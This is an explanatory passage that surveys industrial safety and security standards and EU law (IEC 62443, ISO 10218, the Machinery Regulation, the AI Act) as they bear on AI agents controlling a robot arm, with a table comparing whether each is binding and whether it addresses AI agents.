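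The IEC 62443 standards set security requirements for industrial control systems. Part 3-3 has four security levels. The lowest requires the system to enforce the permissions of human users, and the second extends this to software processes and devices, which would include an AI agent. The highest also requires two people to approve some actions, but the standard advises against this where an immediate response is necessary, such as in an emergency shutdown. The standard also requires that access control not prevent a safety function from starting. If an attack makes normal operation impossible, the system must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state.

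The robot safety standard ISO 10218, revised in 2025, prohibits any other source from starting a movement while a person has local control of a robot through a handheld device. In the arm cell, the lock in the arm controller could enforce this. The standard also requires the emergency stop to override every other control.

European machinery law similarly requires that, on machines with several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, adds that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. It also requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. It is unclear whether this last rule covers an agent whose model stays fixed after installation but whose plans change with every order.

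The EU's AI Act may apply too. Kolhe (2026), an employee of the identity-software company Okta, notes in the article *AI Security* that the Act treats AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. Kolhe argues that people cannot review every decision when a system makes thousands a minute, so software has to enforce the limits and refer only exceptions to people.

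| Document | Binding? | Does it address AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | No | Yes, by name |
| Aviation standard F3269-21 | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | Covers machine learning in general |
| US guidance on closed-loop medical devices | No | No, and it gives no specific advice on machine learning |
| IEC 62443 | Only through law or contract | Only as software processes |
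| ISO 10218 | Only through law or contract | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, once it applies | Partly, through "self-evolving" behaviour |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with duties that begin in stages | Covers AI systems by their use |

The binding rules therefore mostly cover the machine and its safety functions, while the document that discusses AI agents most directly is voluntary. None of them specifies which agent may command the arm, but several determine what must still work after the policy engine refuses a command: the emergency stop, the handheld control and the safety functions.
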